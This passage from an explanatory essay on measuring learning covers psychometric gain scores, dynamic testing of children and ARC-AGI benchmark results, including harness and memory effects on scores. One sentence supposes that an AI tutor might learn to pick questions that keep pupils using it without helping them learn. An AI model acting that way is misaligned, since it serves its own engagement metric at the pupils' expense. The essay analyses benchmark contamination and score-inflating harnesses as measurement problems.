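The predicted success rates stay the same, so no test result could be evidence for one scale over the other, but the sizes of the gains change. On items with a difficulty of 0, a rise from 10% to 50% is a gain of 2.2 on the Rasch scale, twice the gain from 75% to 90%. On the new scale, the first rise is a gain of 0.9 and the second is a gain of 6.

Gains can also be measured by the practice they require. On the learning curve used earlier, the fast learner needs about 510 examples to get from 50% to 70% and about 2,300 to get from 90% to 99%. By this measure, Ben's gain would be 4.5 times Anna's, compared with 2.8 times on the Rasch scale.

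Learners' gains are easier to compare when they start at the same level. If two pupils both start at 50% and the first reaches 70% while the second reaches 80%, the second pupil gained more on any scale that keeps abilities in the same order.

### Is there a general ability to improve?

If learning ability is a single trait, people who improve quickly at one task should also improve quickly at others. The American psychologist Herbert Woodrow looked for such a trait in the 1930s and 1940s. *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements* (Stake, 1961) describes how he gave people long practice at tasks such as adding numbers, rearranging letters into words and crossing out letters according to complicated rules. Their gains were generally not significantly related to their intelligence scores.

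Woodrow then fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's progress and used its steepest slope to measure their ability to improve. The slopes correlated at only 0.36 even between two parallel tasks. Woodrow concluded that people have specific learning abilities for different tasks and no general one.

Stake thought this conclusion went too far, because Woodrow's tasks required little more than quick perception and skill with numbers. In a new study, 240 children attempted 12 tasks, most of them closer to schoolwork. They memorised lists of words, answered questions about a story, filled in patterns of numbers and found their way through an electric maze. They usually had six tries at each task. Stake fitted a curve to each child's results and used it to estimate how many errors the child would make before mastering the task.

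Children with higher IQs made fewer errors. On 11 of the 12 tasks, the number of errors correlated more strongly with IQ (0.3 to 0.6) than it typically did with errors on the other tasks (0.1 to 0.3). Stake also found that tasks involving numbers formed one group and certain memory tasks another, but found no general learning ability beyond what ordinary one-time tests measure. Once Stake took aptitude into account, the learning results no longer helped predict school marks.

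This gives some support to Yang and Kunda's view that a person's test score reflects learning ability better than an AI system's does. The support is limited because a child who does well on the first try makes fewer errors in total, whether or not that child learns faster. Stake also warned that the results might not apply to longer-term learning, such as learning a new language.

### The trouble with subtracting scores

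Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, advise researchers to avoid gain scores for almost every purpose. One reason is that random errors in the first test affect the apparent gain. Suppose two pupils learn nothing between two tests, and each would score 60 on average. One has a bad day on the first test and gets 55, while the other is lucky and gets 65. If both get 60 on the second test, the unlucky pupil appears to have gained 5 marks and the lucky one to have lost 5. A school that picked "fast learners" by their gains would tend to choose pupils who had done badly on the first test by chance.

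Gains can also be much less reliable than the scores they come from. *Reliability* is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same people, so it would be 1 if there were no random error. If both tests have the same reliability r and the same spread of scores, and the scores before and after correlate at c, Cronbach and Furby's formula simplifies to

reliability of the gain = (r − c)/(1 − c)

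If two good tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gain between them is only 0.5. When pupils finish in nearly the same order as they started, their real gains differ little, so random error makes up much of the variation in their measured gains.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996) replied that this pessimism depends on misleading assumptions about the numbers in such formulas, and that simple gains can be more useful than psychologists believed. In the example, if some pupils improved far more than others and the correlation fell to 0.5, the reliability of the gain would be 0.8. Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change. If every pupil really gained ten marks, the reliability of the gains would be zero because the true gains would not differ,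 even if the test measured each one to within a mark.

Random error is easier to reduce for an AI system than for a pupil, because a tester can run the same model many times from the same starting point. More runs do not address another of Cronbach and Furby's objections, that a task may draw on different abilities as people get better at it. They cite Edwin Fleishman's studies of people practising physical coordination tasks, in which early scores correlated with general cognitive ability and later scores correlated more with coordination.

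Cronbach and Furby suggest that people with high cognitive ability work out what to do within the first few trials and then have nothing more to gain from understanding the task. Others are still working it out, so they gain more in the later trials. This can mislead a tester, as the two learners in the earlier table show. Between 10,000 and 50,000 examples, the slow learner improves by 36 points, while the fast learner hardly improves because it has already mastered the task.

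Cronbach and Furby recommend using the first score to predict the second instead of subtracting it from the second. If pupils who start at 40 usually finish at 60, a pupil who starts at 40 and finishes at 72 has done 12 marks better than expected. This largely avoids the need to compare gains from different starting points, but they caution that it is hard to rule out luck when a gain is unexpected.

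They also see little reason to define learning ability as the final score minus the whole initial score. Subtracting half of the initial score might give a better measure. Researchers would have to find out which combination of the two scores best predicts what learning ability should predict.

### Embretson's model of change

The psychologist Susan Embretson kept the idea of individual change but built it into the Rasch model, in Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*. Her model gives each person an initial ability, θ₁, and a *modifiability*, θ₂, which is the change between the first test and the second:

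before teaching: P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ − b))

after teaching: P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ + θ₂ − b))

A third test would add θ₃ for any further change. On items with a difficulty of 0, a modifiability of 0.85 raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70% for someone with an initial ability of 0, and from 90% to 95.5% for someone with an initial ability of 2.2. These changes count as equal only because the model uses the Rasch scale, so the objection about equal steps still applies.

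The model also requires each item to have the same difficulty before and after teaching. To connect the testing occasions, Embretson gives groups different versions of the test in different orders, so that each item appears at every stage.

Embretson (1992), in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*, applied the model to 582 US Air Force recruits. They took a test of spatial ability in which they worked out what a flat shape would look like when folded into part of a cube. They then practised for about ten minutes with wooden models that had hinged sides, and took another version of the test. After a short lesson on strategy, they took a third. Embretson left 78 recruits out of the analysis of answers because the model could not estimate the ability of anyone who got everything right or everything wrong on at least one version.

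Some of the recruits then used a computer tutor to learn how current flows through electronic circuits, a subject they knew little or nothing about. Modifiability helped predict how well they learned it. This is better evidence than a correlation with school marks, which may reflect what pupils knew before a course began.

The model makes little difference to predictions from an ordinary fixed test. Embretson reports a correlation of 0.95 between modifiability and the simple gain in marks. The model's main advantage is that it makes clear what the tester assumes about gains at different levels. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) later developed models of the same kind that can compare groups of pupils and track several areas of mathematics separately.

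### Teaching during the test

The recruits took a *dynamic test*, in which the examiner teaches people as part of the test. The idea responds to an objection that the psychologist Walter Dearborn raised at a 1921 symposium on intelligence. He said that ordinary tests measure what people already know, which is not necessarily what they can learn.

*Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) describes two common formats for dynamic assessment. In one, the examiner teaches the child something new and then tests the child on it, often with a test before the teaching for comparison. In the other, the examiner gives a more explicit hint after each mistake and counts how many hints the child needs.

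In one such test, Dutch children learned to match unfamiliar Hebrew letters with speech sounds in a computer game. They then had three minutes to read as many common Dutch words as they could, written in those letters. An ordinary reading test would have measured how well they already read the Dutch alphabet, which also depends on their previous teaching.

Dixon and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of whether dynamic tests help to predict children's later reading. Dynamic tests typically explained about 5% of the differences between children beyond what ordinary tests explained. If ordinary tests explained 50%, for example, adding a dynamic test would raise this to 55% and the correlation between predicted and actual reading from 0.71 to 0.74. The figure varied widely between studies. In one that took account of many other skills, a dynamic test of decoding words explained only another 1% of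 the differences in reading comprehension.

The benefit of dynamic testing may not last. In a Danish study, a dynamic test of whether kindergarten children could identify speech sounds explained an extra 7% of the differences in reading at the end of kindergarten and 3% the following November. By the end of first grade, its contribution was no longer statistically significant. In another study, children's first answers to comprehension questions helped predict their progress, but their second answers, after a hint, did not.

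The 5% is only what the dynamic test adds to an ordinary test in explaining differences in later reading. Learning ability may account for more of those differences, because children had to learn what they know on the ordinary test, and their scores on it already reflect some of that ability. A score after teaching also reflects what the child knew before, unless the tester separates that from what the child learned, as Embretson does.

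Supporters of dynamic tests expect them to be most useful for children who have had fewer opportunities to learn, including those who speak another language at home. None of the studies in the review checked whether the tests predicted reading better for these children than for others. Most of the tests with reported times took 15 to 20 minutes. Binet and Simon had rejected even a five-minute learning exercise as too long for their examination.

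### Ability as a trajectory

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) places ordinary and dynamic tests in one framework. *Static measurement* treats ability as a single number, θ, that stays fixed during the test, while *dynamic measurement* treats it as a trajectory, θ(t), the subject's ability at time t.

Measuring ability at only two times can hide changes between them. Truong and colleagues report the estimated ability of successive 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on a safety benchmark: −0.63 in January, 0.79 in March, 0.99 in June and 0.02 in November. A tester who compared only January and November would have found a gain of 0.65 and missed the drop of 0.97 after June.

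The framework divides change by when it happens. Change within a session includes learning from feedback, practice and tiredness. Change between sessions includes private study and forgetting, or further training for an AI system. To describe change within a session, a tester needs a rule for how each answer affects ability. The simplest that Truong and colleagues list is

new ability = old ability + step × (result − chance of success)

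where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a step of 0.4, a correct answer on an item with a 50% chance of success raises ability by 0.2, and a wrong answer lowers it by 0.2. This is a sensible way for a tester to revise an estimate of someone's ability. It is less convincing as an account of learning, because people often learn from having a mistake corrected. Truong and colleagues note that the wrong choice of rule can bias the estimates of ability.

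A tester may be unable to separate changes in ability during lessons from changes between them. Suppose a pupil has one lesson a week and gains 1 unit of ability from the start of one lesson to the start of the next. The pupil may have gained the whole unit during the lesson, or gained 1.5 units and then forgotten 0.5 during the week, or gained nothing from the lesson and the whole unit from homework. All three explanations fit the same results.

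Even if the test comes at the end of the lesson, the pupil's ability changes during the test if the pupil learns from feedback on each question. Truong and colleagues suggest including some questions without feedback, though even these may teach a little through practice. Another option is to vary the number of lessons. If the pupil gains 1 unit in a week with one lesson and 1.5 units in a week with two, the extra lesson appears to have added 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the rest of the week. This works only if lessons and weeks have roughly constant effects. A tester can also assume that ability changes smoothly between sessions, but then the answer depends partly on that assumption.

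### Better marks from an AI tutor

Truong and colleagues give the example of a school district that introduces an AI tutor. The tutor chooses questions to suit each pupil, and by the end of the year the pupils are answering more questions correctly. They may have learned, or the tutor may be giving them easier questions. The tutor may also have learned to choose questions that keep pupils using it instead of ones that help them learn.

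In the Rasch model, a rise from 60% to 75% correct means that ability minus difficulty grew by 0.69. If the questions are as hard as before, the pupil's ability rose by 0.69. If the questions are 0.69 easier, the pupil's ability did not change, and if they are one unit easier, it fell by 0.31. A pupil who stays at 75% while the questions become one unit harder has gained one unit of ability that the percentage does not show.

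The tester therefore needs another source for the difficulty of the questions, such as the results of pupils who did not use the tutor. The tutored pupils' answers alone can't show whether higher scores in June mean that the pupils improved or that the questions were easier. Repeating the September questions in June doesn't fully solve this, since pupils may remember them. A separate test with new questions of known difficulty and no feedback gives better evidence of whether ability rose. The district would still need to compare pupils with and without the tutor to find out whether the tutor caused the rise, because pupils also learn from teachers, homework and one another.

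When the learner is an AI system, a tester can often keep testing from affecting learning. The tester tests a saved copy of the model and its memory, then discards the copy, while the original continues from where it stopped. The test items still need known difficulties, and the developer must not train the system on them between tests.

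## What tests of learning show about current AI systems

The best-known tests of how AI systems learn during a test began as a set of grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet published them in 2019 alongside the definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle is a very small learning task. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles does not help.

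Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of both. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a system trains its model further on a puzzle's few examples before answering. In 2025, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. That year's winner scored only 24%. Large commercial models now solve nearly all the puzzles in both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

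Some of this success may come from practice before the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this, the model has little left to learn from the examples in a new puzzle. The foundation suspects that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, though this does not show how much the practice raised its score.

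### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The foundation tells an AI model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

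Each game has several levels. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A game is therefore a learning task in Yang and Kunda's sense, except that the experience and the test happen together, since every move can both teach the player something and count towards the score.

The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge would help. The games rely on ideas such as objects that persist, simple geometry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures, or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the foundation looked for a program that could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. If each game had a 100-line solution, for example, a 100-line program that solved both would mean the games were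 too similar.

The foundation also checked that players could not win by luck. Random play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the foundation allowed exceptions for the opening levels. Random play beats the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median time of 7.4 minutes. The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 hidden games for testing commercial models and another 55 for the competition. The hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

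The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the human tests that the average tester did much worse, scoring 48%.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player took:

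level score = (human baseline/player's actions)²

The human baseline for a level is the number of actions the middle performer took among the people who completed it. If four people completed it, the foundation uses the third-best. People who gave up do not count, so the baseline for a late level comes only from people who reached and completed it. METR's task lengths have a similar bias because METR averages only the times of successful attempts.

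For a level with a baseline of 10 actions, the formula gives these scores:

| Player's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. Without the squaring, a player who needed twice as many actions as the baseline would still get 50%. The last row is the foundation's own example, but it cannot occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline on a level, so the model would score 0% on that level instead of 1%.

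Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. Suppose one player completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Another matches the baseline on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth. The first player scores 25% and the second scores 40%. A game score therefore combines how much a player learned with how quickly, and only the results for each level separate the two.

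This scoring system counts only key presses, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each one without penalty. The score is therefore close to Chollet's idea of skill per unit of experience, with actions standing in for experience. It does not measure how much computation the model uses.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

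Small specialised programs had already had some success with the games. In a preview contest in summer 2025, a team from Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this program and the runner-up as informed search, since both tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. Their scores cannot be compared with later ones because the games were different.

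Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives some of the results that ARC Prize lists, with scores on the earlier puzzles for comparison.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
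| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score about two points apart on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 differ by 2.5 points on the puzzles and 92 on the games. A model that can infer a rule from a few examples evidently can't always work out a game by playing it. However, not all of these gaps reflect differences between the models, because the list combines results from different harnesses.

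### What GPT-5.6 forgot

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6's low score because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. It found two causes in the foundation's harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and accompanying brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 40 pictures would fill that space.

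OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions. The other, called *compaction*, summarises the older part of a long history instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

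The model's parameters were identical in both runs, so the whole improvement came from what the model could remember. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the result is consistent with ARC Prize's own test of the next model with more memory. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more. The 38.3% also can't be compared with scores on the hidden games, which are harder. With the official harness, the same model scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

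ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up with no provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But a shared set-up may not treat all models equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the set-up deletes that reasoning than a model trained to write everything down.

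### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both the *standard harness* and the *provider adapter*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total cost at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

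| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the standard harness, more thinking raised Astra's score by 24 points. It also made the test cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more thinking made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

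One possible explanation is that a model that keeps its earlier conclusions does not need to reach them again. Another is that the adapter scores were so close to 100% that they had no room to rise. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but the amount of text the model produced supports the first. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

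TNW also corrects a comparison that many news outlets made, including TNW itself. They compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in under two months, and memory settings cannot explain it.

The foundation announced its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores of three newer models with the standard harness. The adapter column also includes Claude Fable 5.2's score from ARC Prize's list. The list does not name the harness, but the score is so much higher that it presumably comes from an adapter.

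| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points with one harness and trails by about 2 with the other. Argon trails Fable by 31 points with the standard harness but nearly matches it with the other. A claim that one of these models learns unfamiliar games better than another therefore has to specify the harness.

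### Whose learning counts

As in *Learning on the Job*, the learner in these games is the model together with its memory. Wiping that memory after every move would make for a poor test of learning, as it would with a person. The standard harness lets the model leave itself notes, so the score partly reflects how well the model decides what to write down. That skill is useful, but a model might lack it and still be very good at working out rules.

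The foundation's worry about harnesses is reasonable, because a harness can contain knowledge that the model never acquired. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. The people did all the learning, much as Sanghi and Dowe had done the learning for their IQ-test program.

A harness from Duke University, which let a model run its own code to search a game's history, is a less obvious case. Its developers looked at only three of the public games while building it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but that the model scored 0% on a game called BP35 with or without it. The foundation concludes that harnesses built for particular games do not transfer to new ones. The BP35 result is good evidence that this harness had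 limits, but the TR87 result suggests that it could transfer, since the developers did not have access to that game when they built it.

Faisal reports that by December the foundation had awarded first place in the competition's paper track to Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's developers, and co-authors. Their approach gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. The foundation had predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

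A practical test is whether the memory is empty when a game begins. If it is, anything the model later retrieves from it is something the model found out by playing. The provider adapter appears to pass this test, since it only preserves and summarises the model's own work. Replayed human moves fail it, and hand-written advice on how to approach the games falls in between, because it may not reveal any rule but still replaces some of the model's exploration.

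ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within one game, and the notes in the standard harness last only for that game. Testing whether a system improves from one task to the next requires a sequence of related tasks. Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, uses this approach and is meant to keep even a strong model from doing well unless it learns from earlier instances.

As with the pupils' marks under the AI tutor, scores may rise over such a sequence only because the later tasks are easier. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of the first ten tasks and 70% of the last ten. The tester also runs a copy whose memory is erased after every task, and its success rate rises from 40% to 55%. Since the copy could not learn from one task to the next, its 15-point rise comes from easier tasks, and only the remaining 15 points of the agent's rise come from what it remembered. In Rasch units, memory raised the agent's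 ability on the last ten tasks by about 0.65. The comparison works even if the tester does not know how difficult each task is, because the agent and the copy attempt the same tasks.

The two runs of GPT-6 Astra are an incomplete version of this experiment. They show how much the adapter's memory adds to the model's own notes, but not how much the notes help compared with having neither.

### What a score of 100% hides

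The foundation decided in advance that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when its action efficiency, averaged over hidden games that are new to it, matches or exceeds the human baseline. Astra essentially reached this target with the adapter in September. Several later models have scored between 96% and 100%, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. This is a ceiling effect like those in ordinary tests, but the foundation's rules create part of it.

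The foundation caps the ratio of the baseline to the player's actions at 1.15 on each level, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. (The rules state that the highest score for a level is 115%, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132%.) The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. So if the baseline is 100 actions on every level, a player who needs 100 actions per level and a player who needs 40 both get a perfect score.

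A player can get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level. Under the printed formula, a player who beats the baseline by a wide margin on the first four levels of a five-level game earns enough extra credit to take about 68% more actions than the baseline on the last and hardest level. If each level's score is capped at 115%, the player can still take about 20% more.

The action counts are more informative than the capped scores that conceal them. ARC Prize reports that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A model that matched the baseline would take about twice as many actions as Astra and would also score 100%. Publishing the ratio between the model's actions and the baseline's for each level would keep the scale useful for somewhat longer.

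Even the action count combines actions spent finding out how the game works with actions spent carrying out the solution. The foundation estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understood a level would need, and subtracting this from the total gives a rough count of the actions spent on learning. Suppose the estimate for a level is 8 actions, the human baseline is 20, and a model takes 14. The model used 30% fewer actions in total. But if both played perfectly once they understood the level, the person spent 12 actions learning it and the model spent 6, half as many.

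This correction is limited because every level requires a minimum number of actions. Once models routinely come close to that minimum on their first attempt, the games will be too easy to measure their learning, however the foundation scores them. A model that needs almost no exploration may also have recognised the game as similar to one it already knew.

Astra still costs far more per game than people do, even though it learns from fewer moves. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

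### Practice before the game

The rise from 0.5% to 100%, like the scores on the older puzzles, may reflect training on similar tasks. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says it wants to report results only for systems that were not prepared this way, but it cannot fully enforce this because it has no access to the training data of commercial models.

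Two findings suggest that Astra learned a good deal during the games. First, its score at maximum effort was 36 points lower when the harness discarded its reasoning. The drop would have been small if the model had already known the rules of the hidden games. Second, ARC Prize found that the model described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves.

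Neither finding rules out practice on similar games, which could have taught the model how to explore such games efficiently without revealing the rules of any particular one. The model would then be better at learning, but perhaps only at learning games of this kind. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. Competition entries are deliberately built for the benchmark, so this score reflects the team's knowledge of the games as well as the system's learning.

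The games also cover only a narrow range of what can be learned. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### The training behind the learner

Astra's results show that a trained model can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but they don't show how efficient its training was. The foundation's older puzzles can give some evidence about training procedures, because small models can attempt them without any general training first. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It was not pretrained on internet text, so its skill came from its design and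 whatever its developers trained it on for this purpose. Judging how efficiently it learned would still require knowing how many practice puzzles that training included.
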